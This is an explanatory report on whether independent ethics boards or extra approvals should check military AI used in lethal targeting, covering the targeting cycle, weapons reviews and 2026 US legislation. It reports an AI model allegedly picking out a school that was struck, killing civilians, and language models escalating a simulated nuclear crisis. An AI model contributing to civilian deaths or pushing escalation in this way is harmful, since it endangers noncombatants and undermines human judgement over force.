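# Independent Ethics Boards and Additional Authorisation for AI in Lethal Military Force

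## How lethal force is approved now, and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage for targets, to rank what they find and, with some weapons, to attack without a further human decision. Commanders approve lethal force and answer for it to more senior commanders and, ultimately, to ministers. Some people want to add a further check. One option is an independent ethics board, a standing group that reviews military uses of AI on ethical grounds. Another is an additional authorisation layer, which requires a different person or body to give a further approval before a system enters service or a strike goes ahead.

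Some opponents of ethics boards and additional authorisation would keep approval with commanders, because they think whoever runs the battle should make the decision and take the blame. Others want states to prohibit certain uses of AI that they think no board or extra signature can make acceptable. A board is independent to the extent that the organisation under review does not alone appoint, chair, fund, brief or dismiss it, so a board can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

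### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most AI used in targeting today is decision support, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide. Sari (2026) gives Project Maven as a leading example in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study of what attackers must check before they strike. Maven, a US Defense Department programme, uses computer vision to mark objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts.

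An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It need not contain any AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that fires at incoming missiles, has worked this way since 1980. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also counts landmines as autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically aim such weapons only at missiles, radars, warships and similar targets, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. The ICRC is concerned about the trend towards mobile, offensive versions with a wider range of targets.

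Whether a system acts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon can depend on a setting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without that decision. Decision support can also become autonomous in practice if the operator approves whatever appears on the screen.

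By June 2026, government experts negotiating at the United Nations had a draft definition under which a weapon counts as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. Some delegations prefer a looser "and/or" between those functions. Sari sets out the objection that, under the stricter wording, a weapon could fall outside the definition if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. Adding an approver who exercises no real judgement might then subject the weapon to weaker rules.

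### Four points at which a check can sit

General policy comes first and covers every weapon a force owns. Its wording tends to be loose, leaving someone to decide later what counts as "appropriate". Under a 2023 US directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this rule with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

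In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes current practice as human-initiated and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The U.S. Air Force rewrote its own targeting manual to match the joint doctrine and added new requirements on civilian harm, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

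System approval is permission to develop or field a weapon or AI tool. An authority gives it once, and it covers many later uses. The process includes testing, legal review and, for certain autonomous weapons in the United States, a review by senior Pentagon officials. It can begin well before a finished product exists. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) notes that a defence ministry can require safety and explainability in its calls for tender, so a company must meet these requirements to win the contract.

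Strike approval is permission to attack a particular target at a particular time. Most public argument about "a human in the loop" is about this step.

Review after the event ranges from a unit's own after-action report to a criminal investigation. It comes too late to protect the people attacked and can only change later attacks. It can also be slow. On 28 February 2026, US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Four and a half months after the strike, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) reported in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the department had still issued no official statement.

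### The duties on whoever approves a strike

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the people who plan or decide on an attack. The rule of distinction allows them to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that they should expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

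All three require judgement about a situation that may change within the hour. The ICRC insists that humans must make that judgement and stay accountable for it, whatever technical tasks they hand to a machine.

### One target through the cycle

NATO forces pick targets through a procedure called the joint targeting cycle, and other armed forces use variants of it. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) divides the cycle into six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing the available means of attack, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. These phases can overlap or loop back to earlier ones.

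Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds rockets. NATO's governing council has already decided which types of target its forces may consider. The analysts locate the building, describe it and work out what it contributes to the enemy's operations. It then goes on a list of candidate targets. AI has changed this step more visibly than most, because finding targets requires correlating more video, imagery and intercepted communications than people can look through. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that a US Army corps using the Maven software needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

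Next, staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent, and how credible the source is. Sari considers this step hard to automate because assessing credibility requires qualitative judgement, but software does support it. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data, for example to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a given address.

The warehouse then goes to formal validation. Reviewers ask whether it is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would fit the rules of engagement, the force's instructions on when it may fire. A warehouse is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military one, so the first answer depends on whether the rockets are there. Military lawyers advise at this and other steps, but the commander decides. If the warehouse passes, it joins the list of validated targets, possibly with restrictions.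 Some buildings go on a no-strike list instead.

Planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the collateral damage, meaning how many civilians are likely to be within the blast and what else the explosion would damage. Software can help map nearby infrastructure, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that suggests which munition to use. Some forces have also used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian casualties above which a higher authority must make the decision. Dorsey worries that such figures come to replace the proportionality judgement they were meant to inform, and that AI will speed this up by producing more of them, faster.

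Staff rank the validated targets, reportedly with AI help in some forces, and the joint force commander approves the final list. Staff flag sensitive targets at the outset, and these require a further review at strategic or national level before planning can proceed. A minority of strikes therefore already need additional authorisation, though the extra approver belongs to the same military and political hierarchy.

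The approved target passes to the unit that will attack it. Before firing, the crew must obtain positive identification, which means confirming that the building in their sights is the one on the list. AI can track a target until then. One Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. After the attack, analysts assess the damage with some help from software that reads imagery, and their assessment informs the next round of targeting.

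If the rockets leave on a lorry before these steps are complete, the force switches to dynamic targeting, which compresses the steps for targets that appear too late for the full cycle. A commander with the authority to engage approves the specific target against criteria set in advance. In close combat, the people shooting choose their targets without that approval. Requiring one more approver would therefore affect a strike on a warehouse that has been on a list for a week very differently from a strike on a lorry that is about to reach a tunnel.

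According to Sari, no existing system automates the whole of this process. Georgia Tech (2026) argues that American forces could use AI as they did in the wars in Venezuela and Iran because they had spent decades refining the human routines underneath it. The time each step takes has changed most. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. Blanchard and Bruun warn that at such a pace, and with automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), the person who formally decides may end up passively approving.

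### When the weapon selects the target

The user of an autonomous weapon sets a target profile (for example, the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle), an area and a length of time, then activates the weapon. Whatever matches the profile triggers the strike, so the user never picks the individual warehouse or lorry.

Since no human decides after activation, the ICRC places all the legal judgement before it. The commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and duration. It considers this judgement difficult, if not impossible, for objects like the warehouse, whose legal status depends on how someone is using them that day.

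Sari disagrees about the timing. The duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, and knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the object the sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. Part of the duty therefore cannot be completed until the machine has found something. On either view, a second approver who acts before activation can examine the target profile, the map and the time limit, but not an actual target, so approving the strike has become more like approving a system.

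### What a weapons review covers

The main legal check when a system is approved is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts its own legal reviews.

The reviewer assesses the weapon in its normal or expected use, and so must be able to understand and predict what it will do. The ICRC adds that a weapon needs a new review if a modification alters its function. Machine learning can make such a modification without any change to the hardware, if it changes how the weapon selects or engages targets.

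An Article 36 review assesses whether using a weapon would be lawful, not whether it would be right, and it does not approve particular attacks. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. It is also unclear how far Article 36 covers decision support, since software that recommends a target is not obviously a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's view that states should review such software when it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. They add that states have yet to address the matter systematically.

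### Kinds of board, and how a board differs from an approver

An ethics board could take up some of what the weapons review leaves out. How much difference it makes depends on its powers.

An advisory board gives an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore. France's Defence Ethics Committee, which the armed forces ministry set up in January 2020, is advisory. The body that Persi Paoli and Afina recommend would also be mainly advisory. Its ethicists, lawyers and experienced officers would examine a project while it is still a concept and ask, for instance, whether the plan deals with bias.

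A certifying board attests that a system meets a stated standard, and the project needs that certificate to move to its next stage. A vetoing board can stop the project on its own judgement. A compulsory certificate works much like a veto unless it can be waived, meaning that a senior official can make a recorded decision to skip the required review. If a minister can waive the certificate, the board can delay the project and cause embarrassment, but it cannot stop the project.

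Any of these boards would normally review a class of uses, such as using a particular piece of software against one kind of target under set conditions. The board can take months, call in engineers and ask for error rates, and one decision may govern thousands of later strikes. But it will not know what is inside a particular warehouse on the night of a strike. The person who approves that strike may know, or can at least ask, but has only minutes or hours and cannot reassess in that time how often the software mistakes one kind of building for another.

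The time allowed for a system-level review is a policy choice. In September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered faster approval of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should now finish within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

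## The case for independent boards and extra approvals

Hegseth's 10-day limit on legal reviews shows that the department that wants a weapon also decides how long its reviewers may take. People who favour an outside check think this arrangement fails under pressure, however conscientious the reviewers are. They want somebody who can object without risking a career, who understands the software better than a commander can, and who slows the decision down. They also expect an extra approval to leave a written record and give the public some reason to trust the outcome. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and most of the bills that reached the US Congress in 2026 would give existing officials new duties without creating an outside check.

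### What an outside check could add

An officer who checks a target usually works for the commander who wants to strike it, and that commander may have a say in the officer's next posting. A reviewer appointed and paid by someone else can object with less personal risk. Küsters and Conradie (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, written for the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank. They write that in both the American and the Israeli targeting systems, a person formally approves or vetoes each target the AI proposes. They think these approvals have become nominal, and blame incentives, political resistance to accountability and geopolitical pressure more than the technology.

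Their evidence is mainly investigative reporting and legal analysis, which can show that an approval was shallow without showing that the approver kept quiet to protect a career. They also go beyond the public evidence by treating it as increasingly certain that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, picked out the school in Minab. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, more directly addresses the fear of speaking up. According to Gizmodo, it would protect whistleblowers, which doesn't require a new board.

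The argument from knowledge has firmer support. Older weapons such as the Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and it can fail abruptly when the battlefield differs from those examples, while still reporting high confidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that neither the operator nor the software can reliably detect such a failure as it happens. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests of Maven, the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Maven has had years of development since, but a commander cannot tell from a list of proposed targets what the current figures are, or whether anyone has measured them for this season and terrain.

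Language models also behave in ways that a commander is even less likely to discover. Küsters and Conradie describe an experiment in which Kenneth Payne put three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) through a simulated nuclear crisis. None chose accommodation or withdrawal. When each side found the other's threats credible, the crisis escalated faster, the reverse of what deterrence theory predicts. Küsters and Conradie accept that a simulation is weak evidence about a real headquarters. The experiment also tested models that have all since had successors, so somebody would have to keep repeating such tests, which helps the case for a standing body.

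The Pentagon has few people to do this work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports these figures. Officials wanted more access to people who know the guidelines, but the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

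Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The GAO also recommended fixing the existing office's staff shortage, which would add expertise but not make the office independent. The stronger argument for an outside body is the status of the guidelines. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they are a memo and not a department instruction, so a project team that ignores them breaks no rule.

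One concern is that forces soon come to depend on the systems they field. ARI argues that a programme gains supporters with a stake in it once procurement begins, and that doctrine then adapts to the equipment, so Congress should set its conditions before a system is fielded. Some opponents answer that regulators who act early cannot know what will go wrong. Küsters and Conradie reply that scholars had described automation bias, opaque software and weak accountability years before armies used these systems in Gaza and Iran.

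Supporters of extra approvals for strikes point to the pace of targeting. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could process before Maven, according to Just Security. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Teams can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular building, but it suggests how many requests an additional approver would face on such a day.

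Requiring approval from outside the unit also creates a record, because the unit must submit a request that shows who wanted the strike, what they knew and who agreed. Such a record is more useful to investigators when software is involved, because the harm may come from bad data, a wrong output, an operator's mistake or a combination of these. The GAO survey is a modest example of what an outsider with access can establish. The public knows about the four misaligned projects because an auditor had the authority to ask about them. Software that logs its own outputs could supply much of the record of a strike without any new approver, and several of the bills in Congress rely on logs and record-keeping.

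The claim that boards would build public trust has the least evidence. A coalition of faith leaders asked Congress in April 2026 to require meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), and ARI says its national poll found overwhelming concern among voters. These suggest that people worry about military AI, but they don't show that a board would reassure them. A board that meets in secret and publishes nothing would give the public little basis for trust.

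### Proposals that name a separate reviewer

The ethics board that Persi Paoli and Afina recommend would be mainly advisory. The Biden White House gave independent review more formal weight in 2024, when its guidance required American national security agencies to limit the risks of their AI through measures including evaluations by an "independent reviewing authority".

Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, contrasts this with the defence law that Congress was about to pass in December 2025, which he calls threadbare. That law requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, but it defines performance in general terms such as "efficacy" and "safety". He wants Congress to add detailed safeguards and independent scrutiny. But he notes that the 2024 guidance had an uncertain future and gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive its safeguards.

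ARI proposes that an AI system be certified against standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The company would deliver a standard document, called a model card, that lists the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated the system, the ways it failed in testing, and the uses for which it is not certified. A commander could then check a planned use against the card, which is easier than judging the software from scratch. If the procurement office issues the certificate, however, the proposal gives another duty to officials who are already trying to buy the product, rather than creating a new checker.

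### The Senate bills of 2026

Senators proposed six bills on military AI in the first half of 2026, most of them in May and June. Just Security compared them section by section. Only two would let anyone outside the Pentagon make a decision, and both would give that role to Congress.

| Bill and sponsors | What triggers the decision | Who decides | New checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | A "high-consequence" use, or fielding a fully autonomous weapon | Senior defence officials for the former; Congress, on the defence secretary's petition, for the latter | Yes, for fully autonomous weapons |
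| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | A plan to exempt certain weapons from legal and review requirements | The defence secretary, unless Congress objects | In part |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | An engagement, or a class of engagements | A designated commander | No |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | A waiver of the ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgement | The defence secretary | No |
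| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Any use of force by a covered system | Commanders and operators | No |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly and Cotton) | None: the Pentagon would study how AI affects its personnel | Nobody | No |

Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, wants "clear rules of the road that keep humans in charge", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Her bill classes nuclear command and control, lethal targeting and cyber operations as "high-consequence" uses of AI. Senior defence officials would have to approve each such use and notify Congress, according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. They could delay the notice if immediate disclosure would endanger national security. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association calls the bill ambitious in the same article.

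For fully autonomous weapons, the defence secretary would have to petition Congress. Congress is highly independent of the Pentagon, which does not appoint, fund or dismiss its members. Members would still depend on the Pentagon for most of their information about the weapon.

Gillibrand's bill also contains something close to an additional check on individual outputs, requiring someone to refer uncertain or anomalous results upwards for further human review. This would concentrate reviewers' time on a small share of cases, which matters when there are a thousand targets a day. It would not catch the failure that worries ARI most, in which the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions.

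The bill from Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both Democrats, would give Congress a different role, checking exemptions rather than the weapons themselves. Some weapons could skip the legal and review requirements, including those that the defence secretary judges "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and that a person supervises continuously. Congress would receive notice of the intended use and could object. If it did not, the exemption would stand.

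A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, relies almost entirely on prohibitions. It would bar AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons, monitoring people in the United States in certain ways, or using lethal force autonomously without appropriate human judgement. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Sen. Slotkin, 2026) argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". But the defence secretary could waive the third ban in "extraordinary circumstances", in effect giving permission to their own department, provided the system's error rate did not exceed that of a trained human operator.

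Schiff's bill goes furthest in tying decisions to named people. A designated commander would be accountable under military and international law for each engagement or class of engagements, and operators would have to assess whether the software's outputs comply with the law. Testers would have to try the system in realistic surroundings with civilians present. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions and to design weapons so that commanders understand the context they operate in. These duties make it harder for a commander to blame the machine, but the commander's approval is still the only one required.

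Just Security points out that most of the bills' sponsors treat human judgement as the main safeguard but do not specify how much time, information or independence a person needs to exercise it. An operator who sees only the final recommendation, and not the data or intermediate steps, may satisfy the wording of several bills. The broader testing provisions also do not necessarily specify who should evaluate the system or what result it must achieve. A sponsor who wanted an independent board could have it evaluate the system without changing command authority over strikes.

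### The defence bill and where it stands

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its fiscal 2027 draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework largely follows the Coons–Reed bill, and the Republican majority accepted it. It also adopts substantial parts of the Kelly bill, including the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe this phrase as a guarantee that humans keep authority over lethal force.

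Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and a fail-safe must let them take manual control. The system must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Reviewers would sort systems into two tiers of risk, with a level of human judgement for each. They would examine a system at the design stage and again before fielding, with an updated legal review. The Pentagon would also run a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that units could learn from one another's experience.

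The committee kept Slotkin's three prohibitions and removed her waiver. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its members evidently do not think the framework would slow adoption.

These provisions would not create a new approver. The draft would write into law the review that a 2023 Pentagon directive already requires, and a companion section would require a clear human chain of command. Because only Congress can rewrite a statute, a defence secretary could no longer change the rule, but the reviewers would be no more independent of the department than they are now. An existing Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

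The House draft is looser but covers more of the targeting process. It would require the Pentagon to extend the 2023 directive to AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including software for planning operations, developing targets, choosing munitions and recommending attacks. A weapons review may miss these uses.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls the extension a "big change". He says conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another. Software that does the planning removes some of those checks without anyone deciding to remove them. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, agrees that such systems need legislative oversight but expects it to be hard to loosen the rules quickly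 enough as the technology improves. The Pentagon would write the new rules itself. A separate House provision would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

Neither version was law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate never took up its own because a procedural vote that needed 60 senators failed 50–46 on 14 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's monthly briefing, *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a step towards combining the compromise with stopgap government funding and a farm bill, and said the text might appear that weekend.

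If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both versions lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Reed, a sponsor of the AI framework, is in line to chair the Senate committee and would probably lead any redrafting. In July, Don Beyer, a Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, announced a separate House bill that would also put human oversight into federal law. Beyer's stated reason is that no machine should have "the power to decide to kill a human being on its own".

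### A five-second floor

ARI wants Congress to pass a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI wants to reverse the burden of justification, so that human involvement is the default and a force must give reasons for removing it. In a joint letter to Congress that ARI published, the signatories go further and ask that an operator approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

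The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation. ARI reports that people cannot build even a minimal understanding in less than about three seconds, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. One of the studies it cites tested drivers in a laboratory simulation of automated driving, and another compared aids for telling friendly forces from enemies. Neither task is much like deciding whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. ARI calls five seconds a lower bound and says operators also need training, a display that shows why the machine made its recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it.

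ARI's main example does not fit its proposal well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet with less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI concludes that the distinction between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, yet it proposes a minimum of five seconds. The proposal's exemption for defensive systems would also probably cover the Patriot, which defends against incoming missiles and aircraft.

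An extra human step protects people only if the person taking it knows what it will trigger. After the Tornado accident, the Army added such a step by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person had to act before the system could engage. In a later accident, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, apparently as a preparation, and the system attacked automatically. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the moment.

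The floor would also miss much of the targeting that has caused alarm in 2026, because it applies to autonomous engagements, whereas Maven proposes targets that people then approve. Even if the floor covered those approvals, five seconds would be a very low standard, because one person could review 1,000 targets at that pace in under an hour and a half.

### Checks between states

The cep paper starts from the same complaint about nominal approval. Küsters and Conradie examine stronger forms of human control and a model from cybernetics in which an organisation continually detects and corrects its errors. They conclude, however, that Western governments can defend such reforms strategically only if they pair them with international commitments that others can verify. Without these commitments, they argue, a state that restrains itself accepts disadvantages that its adversaries avoid, and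 does not get the humanitarian or deterrent benefits that would justify them.

This would create a new kind of oversight body, which would check whether a government keeps its promises rather than review individual strikes. It would be more independent than any national board, since no single defence ministry could appoint or dismiss it. But its inspections would be harder than counting missiles, because the time an operator spent on a recommendation is recorded only in classified logs, which a state would have to open to foreigners, perhaps including its enemies.

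## The case for keeping approval within the chain of command

Much of the opposition to boards and extra approvals also comes from the fear that a state which restrains itself will lose to one that does not. As Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns told the Financial Times around the end of May 2026 that there must always be a human in the loop. But he said forces need to be able to remove that person when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes the remark and Britain's 2022 policy, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in choosing and attacking targets.

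Carns went further than most people who want to keep approval with commanders. Most of them believe a commander should decide without needing agreement from anyone outside the chain of command. They think an outside approver would cause deaths through delay, make it less clear who is responsible, duplicate existing law and review, and take decisions on force away from elected governments. Some add that caution about AI also harms people if the software is more accurate than humans. The US government acted on most of these ideas in 2026.

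### Delay as a danger

Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to approve a strike on a lorry carrying rockets. If the reviewer approves the strike and it kills a family, investigators and journalists may trace the deaths to that approval. If the reviewer refuses and the rockets kill a family or a platoon the next day, hardly anyone will connect those deaths with the refusal. A reviewer outside the force, who loses no soldiers either way, therefore has a reason to refuse too often.

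An extra approval step can lead to more deaths than it prevents if targets escape during the delay. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed strikes, 5 are mistakes that would each kill 10 civilians. An extra approver catches 2 of them, saving 20 people. But 6 of the 95 genuine targets escape during the extra hour, and each goes on to kill 4 people. The delay therefore leads to 24 deaths, 4 more than the check prevents. If the targets were buildings, none would escape, and the check would save 20 lives overall. The result depends on how fast targets disappear, how many errors the approver finds and how much harm escaped targets do.

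In a January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. He also wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

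Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September set out procedures based on the same idea, after a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov. Every approval step must have a deadline and someone responsible for it, and if an approver has not acted within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's front office. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers must issue interim or time-limited approvals. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, as Vincent reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026).

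*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the counter-drone effort. The article adds that completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. This makes the reviews less independent, because the task force exists to get counter-drone equipment into use. Officials must also sign an explanation when they refuse a request, which makes approval the easier choice.

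The memo is weaker evidence against an extra strike approval than it looks. It speeds up the approval of counter-drone equipment, where the delays included radio-frequency permits and network authorisations as well as safety and legal reviews. It does not change the rules on using counter-drone weapons, according to the Pentagon's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Shooting down a drone also rarely kills anyone. Hegseth's reasons for approving a jammer faster therefore have little bearing on whether someone should check a strike on an occupied building.

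The war in Ukraine is a better argument against slow system approval. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties there, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Hegseth cites the war to show how quickly forces must adapt such systems. If a board took six months, it might approve a version that soldiers had already replaced.

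On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the US military. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A preparatory team called Project Agincourt will move purchasing decisions closer to frontline units. It will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

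Combat is a realistic test, but it exposes civilians and troops to failures that engineers might have found on a test range. A board could keep up with some changes to a system by approving a set of uses and modifications in advance, then reviewing only changes outside that set. It would have to trust the developers to report those changes.

### When there is time to ask

Missile defence leaves no time to consult an outside approver, since a Patriot crew may have only seconds to act. In some other attacks, the approver cannot be reached at all. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. Once the link is lost, headquarters cannot approve the strike even if there is time, so any check has to come before launch.

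The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine extends the argument to warfare more generally. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine predicts that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking". An enemy's speed matters much more in an artillery duel, where each side is trying to shoot first, than in a strike on a fixed target such as a bridge or an arms factory.

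Armed forces already accept some delay for planned strikes, since they send sensitive targets up for strategic or national review. The school in Minab stood beside a naval base, a fixed site, so planners could have checked the surrounding buildings well in advance. NDTV reports that several targeting experts have suggested an automated comparison of targets with public websites such as Google Maps, to flag anomalies for a person to examine. This check would take little time and would not require a new review body.

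Planned strikes still have time limits, because an attacker may want to hit many sites before the enemy disperses. If each of 1,000 targets took one outside reviewer an hour, five reviewers would need 25 eight-hour days. They could finish before a war began only if the government told them about it in advance, and defenders of the chain of command can reasonably object to that risk to secrecy. Limiting the risk would require a small number of cleared reviewers, who might then become close to the planners they were supposed to challenge.

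### One commander to answer for it

When several people must approve a strike, each may assume that another has checked it. After a bad strike, the commander can point to the board's approval, while the board blames its briefing and the briefing officer blames the software. A commander who decides alone cannot share the blame this way, and so has a strong reason to be careful.

President Trump relied on this idea in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It replaced the Biden administration's guidance, which Trump blamed for "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum attributes public trust in the US military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", and requires commanders and agency heads to "remain responsible and accountable".

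That last phrase refers to the obligations in its paragraph, which covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, although it sounds like a rule about strikes. On civilians abroad, the memorandum generally requires compliance with applicable law and states that AI can help to minimise harm. The April doctrine is more direct, holding commanders responsible for following the law of war in their area whatever automated tool they use.

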